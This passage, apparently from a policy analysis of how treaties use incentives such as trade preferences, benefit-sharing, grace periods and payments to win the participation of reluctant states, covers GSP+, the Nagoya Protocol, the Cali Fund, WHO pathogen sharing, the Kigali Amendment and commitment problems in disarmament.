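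Countries also ratify without this reward. All eight members had joined the disability convention and the Paris Agreement before either was on the list, and the European Commission reports that Bangladesh has ratified every old and new convention without any obligation to do so. Bangladesh may be preparing to apply for GSP+, however, because it is due to leave the least-developed category in 2026 and would lose its present preferences three years later. For the current least developed countries as a group, moving to GSP+ would preserve savings of about €3.3 billion a year, compared with about €0.75 billion under the standard scheme.

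The evidence on practice is weaker. The Commission credits members with real reforms, such as Pakistan reducing the number of crimes punishable by death and Uzbekistan continuing its efforts against forced labour. But its report also describes torture, restrictions on unions, weak courts and too few labour inspectors in many member countries. NDTV's *EU Report Raises Rights Concerns As Pakistan Reaps Billions In Trade Benefits* reports that the EU's assessment of Pakistan found rising enforced disappearances, extrajudicial killings and a deepening crackdown on dissent, but Pakistan kept its preferences throughout.

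It is hard to know how much of the improvement the tariffs caused. The Commission runs the scheme it is assessing, and governments reform for other reasons too. The new regulation cites a 2018 evaluation and a 2021 study that found the GSP had met its general objectives. But those objectives include reducing poverty, so that finding does not show that GSP+ changed how governments treat their citizens. A proper test would compare members with similar countries outside the scheme, before and after the members joined. Even that would be difficult, because governments already planning reforms are probably more likely to apply.

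Withdrawals give some idea of how strong the incentive is. Sri Lanka lost GSP+ in August 2010 after an EU inquiry found that it had failed to apply conventions on civil rights, torture and children's rights. Its government, which had just won a civil war, refused the EU's conditions for keeping the preferences. Sri Lanka regained them in 2017, after voters elected a new government that had its own reasons for reform.

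The EU also withdrew part of Cambodia's Everything But Arms preferences in 2020 and all of Belarus's standard preferences in 2007. Both withdrawals will continue in 2027 because the EU considers that the reasons for them still apply. Cambodia's exports under the scheme were worth €4.2 billion in both 2019 and 2024, while Bangladesh's grew by 24 per cent over the same period. The penalty may therefore have slowed Cambodia's export growth, but it has not brought the political changes the EU wanted.

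The EU has reason to avoid this penalty, because higher tariffs hurt garment workers who have no control over their government's conduct and raise costs for European importers. The new regulation calls withdrawing preferences a last resort. A government that understands this can ratify everything required, make modest reforms and expect to keep its preferences.

The new rules may also weaken the incentive by adding an unrelated demand. From 2027 the EU can withdraw preferences from GSP+ members that persistently fail to take back their own citizens who are in Europe illegally. Suppose a country's preferences are worth €100 million a year and it sees a one-in-four chance of losing them over migration, whatever it does about labour rights. Improving labour rights would then protect only €75 million a year on average.

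A country also loses the preferences, regardless of its conduct, once the World Bank has classed it as upper-middle-income for three years in a row. Mongolia has already been in that class for two years and Cabo Verde for one.

### When linkage produces more than a signature

Linkage is an effective way to get treaties ratified, because ratification is a single public act that a government can time to match its reward. It works best when the treaty requires little of the country or when the government thinks it can ignore the demanding parts. Russia did not have to cut emissions to meet its Kyoto target. A GSP+ member promises much more, but its exporters get the lower tariffs immediately, while any penalty for breaking the promise is uncertain and at least several months away.

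Conduct is harder to change because the other side has to keep monitoring it and keep the reward conditional. Linkage is most likely to work for specific reforms that a government can make without serious political risk, such as a new labour law, especially if exporters lobby for them. It is much less likely to work when compliance would threaten the government's hold on power, as when a ruler is offered lower clothing tariffs in return for tolerating an opposition that could remove him.

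## Sharing the proceeds: genetic resources and pathogen samples

The 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity offered developing states a share of whatever others might earn from those states' plants, animals and microbes. This offer was much harder to value than lower tariffs, because a government that qualifies for lower tariffs can estimate what its exporters will save. The arrangement is a form of benefit-sharing, which means giving others a share of the money, products, access or knowledge that a resource or technology yields.

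Most of the world's species live in the tropics, mainly in poorer countries. When the Convention on Biological Diversity was negotiated, most companies that could turn a plant compound or soil bacterium into a drug were in richer countries. Before the Convention, collectors usually took samples without paying, and companies patented what they made from them. The Convention proposed that species-rich states would conserve nature and let others use it, and that the users would share the results with them.

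### What each side promised

Article 15 recognises each government's authority over genetic resources in its territory. A foreign user needs that government's prior consent and must agree terms with it. In return, the government must try to make access easier for environmentally sound uses. The user's government must take measures aimed at sharing research results and commercial benefits "in a fair and equitable way" with the country that provided the resource.

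The other promises concern technology and money. Under Article 16, developing countries should get relevant technology on "fair and most favourable terms" that also respect patents. Under Article 19, provider countries should have a role in biotechnology research and priority access to its results. Article 20 commits developed members to pay the "agreed full incremental costs" of compliance, a formula similar to the one used by the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund. It also links developing members' performance to the finance and technology they receive, and describes ending poverty as their "first and overriding" priority.

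The Convention on Biological Diversity requires members to set up protected areas and restore damaged ecosystems only "as far as possible and as appropriate". A species-rich state therefore gave up little by joining and gained recognition of its right to control access to its genetic resources. The Convention now has 196 parties, but because its terms are so easy, its membership is poor evidence that the promised share of profits attracted any of them.

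The benefit-sharing terms helped deter the United States, which had the largest biotechnology industry, from joining. President George H. W. Bush refused to sign in 1992 because his administration thought the text threatened patents and exposed the country to open-ended financial demands. President Bill Clinton signed in June 1993, after deciding that the government could address the patent problem by stating how it interpreted the text. The Senate's foreign relations committee backed ratification by 16 to 3 in 1994, but the full Senate never voted.

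By then several large drug and biotechnology companies supported the treaty. The remaining opposition came largely from Republican senators and from farming and property groups, who worried about land use, cost and sovereignty. Ratification needed two-thirds of the Senate, so a minority could block it. Because the United States has not ratified the Convention, it does not require the American government to make its companies share anything.

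### What Merck paid Costa Rica

Negotiators had a model in a 1991 contract between the American drug company Merck and Costa Rica's National Biodiversity Institute (INBio), a private non-profit body. Merck paid about $1 million over two years and supplied roughly $135,000 of equipment. In return, INBio agreed to provide about 10,000 samples from plants, insects and microbes, or about $114 a sample. INBio would also receive a royalty on any resulting drug, at a rate the parties kept secret.

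INBio promised the national parks 10 per cent of the initial payment and half of any royalties. The parks received $100,000, and INBio gained equipment and trained staff. The collaboration with Merck ended in 1999. Merck brought no drug to market from the samples, so there were no royalties to divide. INBio signed contracts with other companies too, but it later ran into financial trouble and handed its collections to the state.

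One contract is a small sample, and drug discovery usually fails. Still, Costa Rica probably had the best conditions any provider could hope for, with a capable institute, a willing company and a clear agreement. Almost everything it received was what Merck had agreed to pay whether or not it found a drug.

### One sample under the Nagoya Protocol

The Convention gave a provider country few ways to find out what happened to a sample in a foreign laboratory. Governments adopted the Nagoya Protocol in 2010 to address this, and it entered into force in 2014. Its text, reproduced on the United Nations treaty portal InforMEA, places obligations on both the countries that provide samples and the countries where they are used.

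Suppose that a French cosmetics company wants to study a shrub from Madagascar:

1. The company asks Madagascar's national focal point, an office that every member must name, which rules apply.
2. It applies for prior informed consent, meaning permission from a government that knows what the company intends to do. If a local community has an established right to grant access to the shrub, the community must also have a say.
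3. The two sides write down mutually agreed terms. These might include a fee of $20,000, a royalty of 1 per cent of sales, a rule on passing the sample to others and a way of settling disputes.
4. Madagascar issues a permit and registers it with an online clearing-house. The registered permit then serves as an internationally recognised certificate of compliance.
5. The company takes the leaves to France. At a checkpoint, such as a body that funds research or approves products, it reports where the shrub came from, and the information goes back to Madagascar.
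6. If the company sells a cream made from the shrub, it pays the royalty under its contract.

The last step is the weakest. The protocol requires France to check that the company had consent and that terms exist, but not to collect the royalty. If the company underreports its sales, Madagascar may have to sue it, possibly in a French court. A company in a country that has not joined the protocol may face no checkpoint.

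By late 2025 the clearing-house listed about 6,300 certificates. India had issued more than half of them, and most members had issued none. The certificates record permissions, many of them for academic work, but not whether those permissions led to any payment.

There is no reliable total for benefit-sharing payments, because most contracts are private. One of the better-known successes is in South Africa, where the rooibos tea industry agreed in 2019 to pay the Khoi and San peoples 1.5 per cent of the price farmers receive, in recognition of their traditional knowledge. The first annual payment, in 2022, was 12.2 million rand (about $700,000). Because the levy applied to a crop that already had a market, the payments did not depend on a new discovery. The overall record is worse. Vishaish Uppal of WWF-India said after the 2026 biodiversity summit that companies were still not sharing their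 profits with the communities that look after nature, almost 35 years after the Convention, according to Common Dreams' *Global Summit Ends Without Securing Finance Commitments Needed to Protect Biodiversity*.

Meanwhile, scientists complained that access had become slower. In a 2018 article in Science, K. Divakaran Prathapan and colleagues, supported by well over a hundred other researchers, argued that national laws made under the Convention were obstructing biodiversity research, including research by scientists in species-rich countries. They relied mostly on experience with permits, and they had an interest in easier rules. A proper test would compare waiting times before and after each country changed its law.

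The complaint is plausible, though. Under the protocol, governments are supposed to simplify access for non-commercial research, but an official cannot know whether a university's sample will lead to a product ten years later. If the official waives the terms and a product follows, the country gets nothing, and the official is blamed for it. Officials are therefore safer applying the full procedure to everyone, which delays a great deal of research that will never earn any money.

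### Genetic data without the sample

A company can now avoid this procedure by using digital sequence information, the genetic data read from samples and stored in online databases. It can download the sequence for a useful enzyme, have a laboratory build the gene and put it into yeast without touching the organism. The provider country then loses its claim unless the original contract covered the data or the database records the source.

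Tracing each use of a genetic sequence would be hard. According to Asianet Newsable's *Global Biodiversity Fund Still Awaits Corporate Payments* (2026), the three main linked databases are free to use and have 34 million downloads a year, but only 16 per cent of their sequences are listed with a country of origin. A tracing system would not show which country to pay for the other 84 per cent.

The Convention's members therefore set up the Cali Fund, which began operating in February 2025. According to Mondaq's *The Cali Fund And DSI*, a company that benefits from sequence data should contribute if its three-year averages exceed two of these thresholds: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. The suggested contribution is 1 per cent of profits or 0.1 per cent of revenue. A company with sales of $1 billion and a profit of $200 million could pay $2 million based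 on profit or $1 million based on revenue.

Contributions are voluntary. The designers had hoped for about $1 billion a year, but by 10 November 2026 the fund had received $10,588 from five small companies. The contribution for one company at the sales and profit thresholds would be $50,000 on either measure, almost five times the total collected.

The money is there in principle. Asianet Newsable cites a study from the London School of Economics that identified 21,690 potential contributors, which could pay about $3.65 billion a year at the suggested rates. Another estimate, allowing for uneven participation and use of the data, was $929 million. The 15 largest drug companies alone could have paid $756 million on their 2025 results, according to UA.News' *Cali Fund receives $7,085 against annual $1bn target*. (One per cent of their combined profits would be about $1.6 billion, so the lower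 figure presumably uses the revenue rate.)

Companies have the same reason to hold back as the states in earlier sections. In The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?*, Juliette Landry of IDDRI, a Paris research institute, said a company may ask why it should pay when its competitors don't. Another adviser quoted there knew of no country that had passed or was discussing a law to encourage contributions.

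Companies also fear paying twice, once to the fund and again under the laws of countries such as Brazil and India. The drug industry's federation objects that not every medicine relies on sequence data. Both objections have some merit as arguments for credits and exemptions, but they do not explain why no large company has paid even a token amount. Astrid Schomaker, the Convention's executive secretary, called the receipts disappointing but said companies need time to trust a new fund, according to El Espectador's *¿Cómo repartir los beneficios de datos de la naturaleza?*.

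The members' summit in Armenia in October 2026 confirmed the recommended rates, according to Miljö & Utveckling's *Pengarna räcker inte*. The summit left other rules, including how to divide the money among countries, to the next one, in Ecuador in 2028. At least half of the money is meant to go to indigenous peoples and local communities.

How the Cali Fund divides its money affects each country's incentive to grant access. Under the Nagoya Protocol, a country earns money by granting access to a particular sample. If the fund pays countries by need or by number of species, a country could refuse all access and still receive its share. A common fund is easier to run than thousands of contracts, but it gives each country less reason to cooperate.

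### Indonesia withholds its viruses

Pathogens give a provider country a stronger bargaining position than plants do, because other countries need them urgently and cannot easily replace them. For decades, national laboratories had sent influenza viruses free of charge to a network run by the World Health Organization (WHO). The network studied the viruses and passed suitable strains to vaccine manufacturers.

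By early 2007 Indonesia had one of the world's highest death tolls from H5N1 bird flu. The government learned that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian virus without permission. It expected richer countries to buy up the supply in a pandemic, and it stopped sending virus samples. The health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, claimed sovereignty over the virus, similar to the sovereignty over plants that the Convention recognises.

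Critics replied that withholding samples of a dangerous virus put everyone at risk, including Indonesians, and some lawyers doubted that the Convention was meant to cover human pathogens. But Indonesia's complaint about vaccines was hard to dismiss. Indonesia later resumed some sharing, though only intermittently, and the dispute led WHO's members to negotiate for four years.

WHO member states adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in May 2011 and agreed to quickly share influenza viruses with pandemic potential. A vaccine manufacturer that receives these viruses signs a contract with WHO and chooses at least two commitments from a list. It can, for example, donate at least 10 per cent of its pandemic vaccine as it is produced, reserve at least 10 per cent at affordable prices, or license its technology to others.

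Companies that use the network also pay an annual contribution. Together they pay an amount equal to half of the network's running costs, and this total was originally about $28 million. The money goes to pandemic preparedness and response rather than to the network itself, and WHO spends most of it on laboratories, disease monitoring and other preparations in countries that need them. The annual money has arrived, but the framework's promises of vaccines in a future pandemic remain untested because there has been no influenza pandemic since 2009.

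The framework's contracts bind the companies that sign them, although the framework itself is not a treaty. WHO could get companies to sign because it controlled the supply of viruses and relatively few companies made influenza vaccine. The framework does not cover seasonal influenza, and some countries' access laws have delayed shipments of seasonal viruses.

### The Pandemic Agreement's missing annex

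After Covid-19, WHO's members tried to extend the same idea to other diseases through Article 12 of the Pandemic Agreement, which they adopted in May 2025. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would aim to give WHO rapid access to 20 per cent of the relevant vaccines, treatments and tests as they produce them. They would donate at least 10 per cent of their production and offer the rest of WHO's share at affordable prices.

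These percentages do not yet bind anyone. Members left the operating rules to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing, which they gave themselves a year to finish. Mondaq's *The Pathogen Access And Benefit Sharing (PABS) Impasse* (2026) explains that they separated the annex to keep one dispute from delaying the whole agreement. But the dispute is still delaying the agreement because states cannot sign or ratify it until the annex is complete, as Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* reports.

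WHO members missed their May 2026 deadline for the Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS). They still had no text to adopt after a ninth round of talks in November, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new goal.

Much of the dispute is about who has to commit first. Developing countries want every user of the samples or data to register and sign an enforceable contract with WHO. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that regional groups representing most of them repeated this demand in September. Developed countries have put speed first and resisted mandatory contracts. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that they also want to let users obtain genetic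 sequences anonymously, in which case WHO could not tell which companies owed anything.

Members also disagree about what companies would owe. Hindustan Times' *WHO’s pandemic pact paralysed over pathogen sharing* lists production licences, payments tied to revenue and products reserved during international health emergencies, a category that includes outbreaks short of a pandemic. Those reserved products matter a great deal to a country facing Ebola, because its outbreak might never qualify for the 20 per cent.

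African countries have proposed a "federated model" in which samples and data would stay with the country or region that collected them. A manufacturer would get access only after accepting a data agreement and signing a benefit-sharing contract with WHO. Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, also reports Pakistan's response to the argument that companies can find the sequences elsewhere. Its delegate said that finding data somewhere is different from having timely, lawful and traceable access to it, and that countries will share faster when they can see what they will get in return.

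Pakistan's point about confidence has merit, but it does not fully answer the objection. If a manufacturer can get a usable sequence from a traveller who falls ill in another country, it may do without lawful access. Negotiating contracts during an outbreak would also cause delays, and the country where the outbreak began would probably suffer first. Companies could avoid most of the delay by signing standard contracts before any outbreak.

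The developing countries' fear is also reasonable. A country that puts a sequence on a public database cannot take it back if the other side does not do its part, just as Canada could not take back the reactor it gave India. A country that shares first has only a promise, which manufacturers under pressure from their own governments may not keep.

### A share later or money now

A share of uncertain profits is worth much less to a government than its headline suggests. Take a royalty of 2 per cent on a drug with sales of $500 million a year for ten years. The figures are invented, and the chance that the samples produce such a drug is probably generous:

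| What the government takes into account | Value today |
|---|---|
| $10 million a year for ten years | $100 million |
| Only a 1 in 100 chance of a successful drug | $1 million |
| First payment at the end of year 13, discounted at 5 per cent a year | $430,000 |
| Only an even chance that the company pays what it owes | $215,000 |

A payment of $250,000 on signing would therefore be the better offer, and in 99 cases out of 100 it would be the only money the country received. The minister who signs the contract will have left office long before any royalty arrives, but conservation costs begin at once. The Multilateral Fund avoided most of this problem by basing payments on what a factory had to spend, so they didn't depend on anyone first inventing or selling something.

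A contingent share does have an advantage when the two sides disagree about the prospects. Suppose the government puts the chance of success at 1 in 50 and the company puts it at 1 in 200. Before any allowance for non-payment, the royalty is worth $860,000 to the government, but the company expects it to cost $215,000. A cash payment would be worth the same to both. But if the company is right, the government has accepted a bad price, and countries that expected "green gold" in the 1990s seem to have made that mistake.

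A better defense of benefit-sharing is that it suits states that control something others need. Such a state doesn't have to rely on goodwill, because it can refuse the next sample if the last promise was broken. It may also do better with a percentage than with a fixed sum agreed before anyone knows what the resource is worth. Indonesia would have struggled to price its virus in 2007, but it could ask for a fixed share of the vaccine.

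This works only while the state controls access to the resource. A plant that grows in five countries gives none of them much leverage, because a company can go to whichever country asks for the least. A virus loses its bargaining value once it has spread abroad, as does a genetic sequence once it is published. States with nothing scarce to withhold are in the weakest position and have more reason to ask for money in advance. They may include most of the states that would receive a share under proposals to spread the benefits of AI.

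## Giving more time: grace periods and separate schedules

Governments that will not pay a reluctant state can offer it more time instead. A grace period is a fixed time during which some members do not yet have to meet an obligation. It needs no funding, but it is still worth money to the state that receives it.

A cost C that falls due in n years has a present value of C/(1 + r)^n, where r is the yearly discount rate. A government that must spend 100 in ten years could invest about 46 today at 8 per cent to cover it. The delay is therefore worth as much to the government as a grant of about 54 today. At 3 per cent the delay is worth only about 26, so extra time is worth most to governments that pay high interest, many of which are poor.

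The formula assumes that the cost stays the same. If a cheaper substitute halves the cost during the delay, the present value falls to 23. States that go first often make this possible, because their companies pay for the research and the early mistakes, and latecomers can copy what worked. The cost can also grow. If a country's stock of factories grows by 5 per cent a year and it must eventually convert them all, the bill rises to 163, with a present value of 75. At 8 per cent growth, the delay saves nothing.

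A grace period persuades a state to join only if some benefit of membership starts early. In the earlier example, compliance cost a state 40 and brought it a gain of 15. If the gain comes from the state's own compliance, a delay postpones both the cost and the gain, so the state loses less but still loses by joining. If the gain comes from trade with members and starts at once, a delay of thirteen years reduces the present value of the cost to just under 15, and the state will join without any payment.

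### Ten more years to use CFCs

The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries below the 300-gram limit a ten-year delay so that they could meet their "basic domestic needs", according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5*.

The gap between rich and poor countries' deadlines later widened from ten years to fourteen. Developed countries had to freeze their CFC use in 1989 and end it by 1996, while developing countries had until 1999 and 2010, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Annex A*. The American agency NOAA explains that the parties moved the developed countries' final date from 2000 to 1996 but did not change the date for developing countries.

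Developing countries' use of the controlled chemicals grew during the grace period, as the treaty allowed. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Report Of The Ninth Meeting Of The Parties* records a 1997 warning that consumption had recently doubled in some developing countries, although Thailand and Cameroon had begun to phase out CFCs ahead of schedule. India made 24,000 tonnes of CFCs in 1997 and used only 7,000 at home, according to Down To Earth's *Ozone protection* (1999). Its output was more than twice the figure Talbot cited for 1990.

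Rising incomes would have caused some of this growth anyway, but the treaty also rewarded it. A country's later limit depended on its average use from 1995 to 1997, so using more in those years entitled it to use more after 1999.

The different deadlines also made smuggling profitable. After 1996, garages in rich countries still needed CFCs to refill old car air conditioners, and factories in developing countries could still legally make CFCs. Smugglers could pass off new CFCs as recycled ones, which remained legal. The scale of the trade is hard to establish, but the 1997 meeting heard a call for urgent action. The parties then agreed to license imports and exports (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 10–14 October 2016*, 2016).

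Compliance with the deadlines was poor at first but later improved. Down To Earth reported in September 1999 that many countries had not yet met the freeze due that July. With payments from the Multilateral Fund, China and India met the 2010 deadline early.

### Two schedules for developing countries under the Kigali Amendment

The 2016 Kigali Amendment on HFCs divided rich countries into two groups and developing countries into another two. Each country's limits are percentages of its baseline. The baseline is the country's average HFC use in certain years plus a share of its baseline for HCFCs, the older chemicals that HFCs were replacing.

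| Group | HFC baseline years | Share of HCFC baseline added | First limit | Final limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most developed countries | 2011–13 | 15% | 90% from 2019 | 15% from 2036 |
| Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | 2011–13 | 25% | 95% from 2020 | 15% from 2036 |
| Most developing countries, including China | 2020–22 | 65% | 100% from 2024 | 20% from 2045 |
| India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and six Gulf states | 2024–26 | 65% | 100% from 2028 | 15% from 2047 |

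India originally asked for a freeze in 2031. China proposed 2025 or 2026, and Latin American and Pacific island countries were willing to accept 2021, according to the Shakti Foundation, an Indian energy charity.

Two researchers from an Indian institute set out the case for delay in The Hindu. They expected India's air-conditioner market to grow rapidly only after 2025. One substitute for car air conditioners cost four to ten times as much as the existing gas, and others still needed testing in Indian heat. A study by their institute and an Austrian one estimated that the phase-down would cost India €12 billion by 2050 under India's proposed schedule and €34 billion under the North American one. These totals are undiscounted, so the difference does not come from discounting later costs. But they leave out costs after 2050, which may make India's later schedule look less expensive than it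 is.

During the talks, India offered to accept a 2024–26 baseline if rich countries cut their use by 70 per cent by 2027 instead of 2030 and provided more money and technology, according to Down To Earth's *The five baseline proposals submitted at the talks in Vienna*. India got that baseline, and most rich countries got a 2029 deadline for the 70 per cent cut.

Kuwait presented the idea of two baselines on behalf of the developing countries. Canada objected that it could not negotiate without knowing which countries would choose which. Latin American, African and island states had wanted earlier action, while Indonesia, Thailand and Cambodia preferred a freeze in 2025. They all accepted a 2024 freeze to secure an agreement. Because the parties were seeking consensus, the ten countries that wanted more time had considerable leverage.

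Hard bargaining seems to have decided which countries got the later schedule, though heat was a real technical problem. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat attributes the schedule to climate, because some substitutes work less well in very hot countries, but this can't be the whole explanation. The Secretariat's *Decision XXVIII/2* lists 34 countries that qualify for a separate hot-climate exemption. Of these, 25 did not get the later schedule, and India, which did, is not on the list.

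Almost all the developing countries in the earlier group met their 2024 freeze, and HFC use in developing countries as a whole peaked in 2022. But the freeze was easy to meet. A country that used 100 tonnes of HFCs a year during the baseline period and had an HCFC baseline of 60 tonnes could use 139 tonnes of HFCs a year under the freeze (ignoring differences in warming effect between the gases). The Indian institute CEEW warned that inflated baselines and late ratification threatened the amendment's aims.

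The later group has an incentive to inflate its baseline until the end of 2026. Three extra tonnes used in one baseline year raise the average by one tonne. Under the group's schedule, this allows a country 16 more tonnes in total between 2028 and 2046. The parties did limit a related abuse by setting a January 2024 cut-off for factory capacity in these countries to qualify for money from the Multilateral Fund.

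The later date also gave these countries little reason to join quickly. Oman ratified only in November 2024, according to IIR's *Oman joins global effort against climate change*, and Saudi Arabia and Pakistan followed in 2025, according to its *Looking back on 2025*. But rich countries were slow too. Only 18 of about 50 had ratified before their first deadline in 2019, according to CEEW.

### Extensions for patents and no deadline for Kyoto

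The WTO's agreement on patents and other intellectual property, known as TRIPS, took effect in 1995. Most developing members had until 2000 to apply it, or until 2005 for kinds of products, such as medicines, that their patent laws did not yet cover. The least developed countries had until 2006.

WTO members have extended that last deadline three times, in 2005, 2013 and 2021, according to Mondaq's *Extension of TRIPS Transition Period for LDCs Until 1 July 2034*. Countries that originally had eleven years to comply may now have almost forty. The Business Standard's *TRIPS transition for LDCs extended by 13 years* reports that, according to Bangladesh's ambassador, the United States and the EU were reluctant to agree to the latest extension. They gave way, perhaps because these countries are small markets for most patent holders. After three extensions, a government has good reason to expect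 another, so it has little incentive to prepare for the deadline.

The Kyoto Protocol set limits only for industrialised countries on a list attached to the 1992 climate convention, and gave developing countries no date for accepting any. This made it easy for developing countries to join, but it helped keep out the United States, then the largest emitter. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95–0 against any climate treaty that set new limits for rich countries without requiring commitments from developing ones in the same period. President Bush gave the exemption of countries such as China and India as a reason for rejecting Kyoto in 2001. Within a few years China had overtaken the United States as the largest emitter of carbon dioxide.

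### When the category outlasts the facts

China kept its exemption because the Kyoto Protocol had no rule for moving fast-growing countries to the list of countries with emissions limits. These countries had to consent to any limit, and they had strong reasons to refuse.

The Montreal Protocol has a similar problem. At the Kigali meeting, the United Arab Emirates, one of the world's richest countries per person, said it was eligible for financial and technical support and would raise the matter the following year.

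The 2015 Paris Agreement replaced Kyoto's two lists of emission obligations with plans that each member writes for itself. This solved the problem of outdated exemptions but made each country's obligation much weaker. Most members submitted their latest plans significantly late, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–21 November 2025* (2025). Governments still argue over who should pay for climate finance. Pakistan's Ministry of Climate Change reports that developed countries tried to have emerging economies such as China and India share the cost.

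A treaty can use a graduation rule to end special treatment once a state leaves the category that qualified for it. The latest TRIPS extension for least developed countries runs until 2034 or until a country leaves that group, whichever comes first (South Centre 2021). The United Nations decides when a country leaves mainly by three tests, which cover income, health and education, and economic vulnerability. A country normally has to pass two of them at two successive reviews, three years apart. This prevents one good year from ending its benefits, but the country may still lose several kinds of special treatment at about the same time.

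An automatic threshold needs no such decision, but it can become obsolete. The Montreal Protocol's 300-gram test, which closed to new entrants in 1999, no longer measures anything useful because CFCs are almost gone.

Review dates are more flexible, but the countries that benefit from a delay also take part in the review. The London Amendment required a review of developing countries' position by 1995, and the parties kept the ten-year delay. The Kigali decision provided for a technology review to consider giving the later group two more years. *Technical Review of Alternatives Relevant to Group 2 Parties* (Carvalho, Maranion and Walter-Terrinoni, 2024) presented that work to the parties. Reviews can also shorten a delay. In 2007 the parties brought developing countries' final date for HCFCs forward from 2040 to 2030 and promised money to help.

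Fairness is a good argument for giving some countries more time. A 2014 industry study cited by Down To Earth put yearly HFC use at about 470 grams per person in developed countries, 117 in China and 17 in India. An immediate freeze at those levels would have held India's use per person below 4 per cent of that in developed countries. But the same figures support an earlier deadline for China than for India, so they do not justify keeping all developing countries in one category permanently. Fairness also matters to the small island states, which did little to cause global warming and wanted earlier deadlines.

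### Time or money

An extra ten years to comply has a political advantage over a grant because no legislature has to approve it and no donor can leave others to pay its share. It is also easier to trust, because once the later date is in the treaty, the recipient does not depend on anyone's next budget.

But other states continue to suffer harm during the delay. In the earlier example, they would gain 90 from the state's compliance. If they pay it 25 to comply now, they keep 65. If they instead let it wait thirteen years, the present value of their gain is only 33. Governments may still prefer delay because this loss never appears in a budget and falls partly on people outside the negotiations.

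Delay can also increase the money that donors have to provide. Before the Kigali deal, the treaty's expert panel compared four proposed schedules for developing countries:

| Proposal | Emissions avoided by 2050 (billion tonnes of CO2 equivalent) | Cost to the Multilateral Fund ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 75.9 | 3.4–5.3 |
| Island states | 74.9 | 4.6–7.0 |
| European Union | 53.3 | 5.6–8.5 |
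| India | 26.1 | 9.3–14.2 |

India's schedule would have cost donors almost three times as much as the North American one and avoided about a third of the emissions, probably because more factories would have started using HFCs and needed conversion later. The panel counted only the cost of converting manufacturing, so its cost figure does not contradict the estimate that India's economy as a whole would save money by waiting.

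The ozone treaty suggests that money usually persuades reluctant states more than extra time does, since the ten-year delay alone did not bring in China or India. Down To Earth's *The road ahead* describes the Multilateral Fund as "pivotal" in getting developing countries to ratify. Even in Kigali, where every developing country received extra time, the EU said that many parties had made additional funding a condition of their agreement.

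Delay is most useful when a country needs time to train technicians or substitutes are likely to become cheaper. It helps less when a small country cannot afford a licensing office now and may still be unable to in ten years. Cuba's delegate raised this problem in July 2026, saying that small users' costs were out of proportion to their consumption, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Draft report of the forty-eighth meeting of the Open-ended Working Group* (2026).

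## Paying states that already have the capability, and whether promises were kept

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Ukraine was left with the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal. Over the next three years it traded the weapons for reactor fuel, money and promises about its borders. Once a government has handed over its warheads, it has nothing left to withhold if the other side breaks its word, unlike a factory owner who can go back to using CFCs if a grant stops.

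Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, explains that states may be unable to bind themselves to an agreement and may later have reason to break it. Suppose that a weapons programme is worth 40 to the state that owns it, and that a rival would gain 100 from its removal. A price of 60 would leave the owner 20 better off and the rival 40 better off. But one of them has to go first, and the other can then decide whether to keep its promise:

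| | Owner | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| No deal | 0 | 0 |
| Both keep the deal | +20 | +40 |
| Owner disarms first, rival does not pay | −40 | +100 |
| Rival pays first, owner keeps the programme | +60 | −60 |

If the owner disarms first, the rival does better by keeping its 60, and if the rival pays first, the owner does better by keeping both the money and the programme. Both can foresee this, so each refuses to go first and they lose a deal worth a combined 60. Raising the price doesn't help, because the rival then saves even more by not paying.

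The problem is worse when the capability also affects the owner's bargaining power. In Powell's basic model, a state will accept any division of a disputed territory that gives it at least what it could expect from a war. Suppose the territory is worth 100, a war would destroy a fifth of its value, and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side then expects 40 from a war, so both do better with a split of 50 each. But if one side gives up weapons in return for that split and its chance of winning falls to a quarter, it can expect only 20 from a war. The other side can then reduce that side's share to 20 without provoking a war. Powell finds that large, rapid shifts in power of this kind can lead to war even when both sides know everything relevant about each other.

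### Paying a state not to build

A state that hasn't yet built a weapon is easier to pay because it can keep the option of building one. The political scientist William Spaniel calls such deals "butter-for-bombs" agreements, and Duck of Minerva's *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* (2012) describes his model. Suppose a bomb would cost a state 100 to build and then raise its share of some disputed benefits from 20 a year to 40. If the state values each year's benefits at 90 per cent of the previous year's, the extra 20 a year is worth 200 in total. Subtracting the cost of the bomb leaves 100, which is worth the same as an extra 10 a year without a bomb.

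The rival can therefore offer an extra 15 a year, which leaves the state better off than building would and costs the rival less than it would lose to a nuclear-armed neighbour. If the rival stops paying, the state can still build. If the state takes the money and builds anyway, it spends 100 to gain another 5 a year, which is worth only 50.

The cost of building has to be moderate. If the bomb cost nothing, the state would demand the full 20 and the rival would gain nothing from paying. If it cost more than 200, nobody would believe the threat to build. The model also assumes that the state can't build in secret. Spaniel (2019) adds in *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements* that a credible threat of preventive war can deter a state from building.

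Expectations about the future can undermine these deals. A state that expects to lose the ability to build nuclear weapons later has reason to refuse payment now, according to the abstract of Spaniel's 2016 Stanford FSI talk, *Bargaining Over the Bomb*, presumably because the payments would stop once the threat had gone. Bas and Coe argue that states make deals either early, when a programme is rudimentary, or late, when it seems close to success. Late deals have to be more generous, so a state that expects to be offered one will refuse an early deal.

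### Ukraine: warheads for fuel, money and assurances

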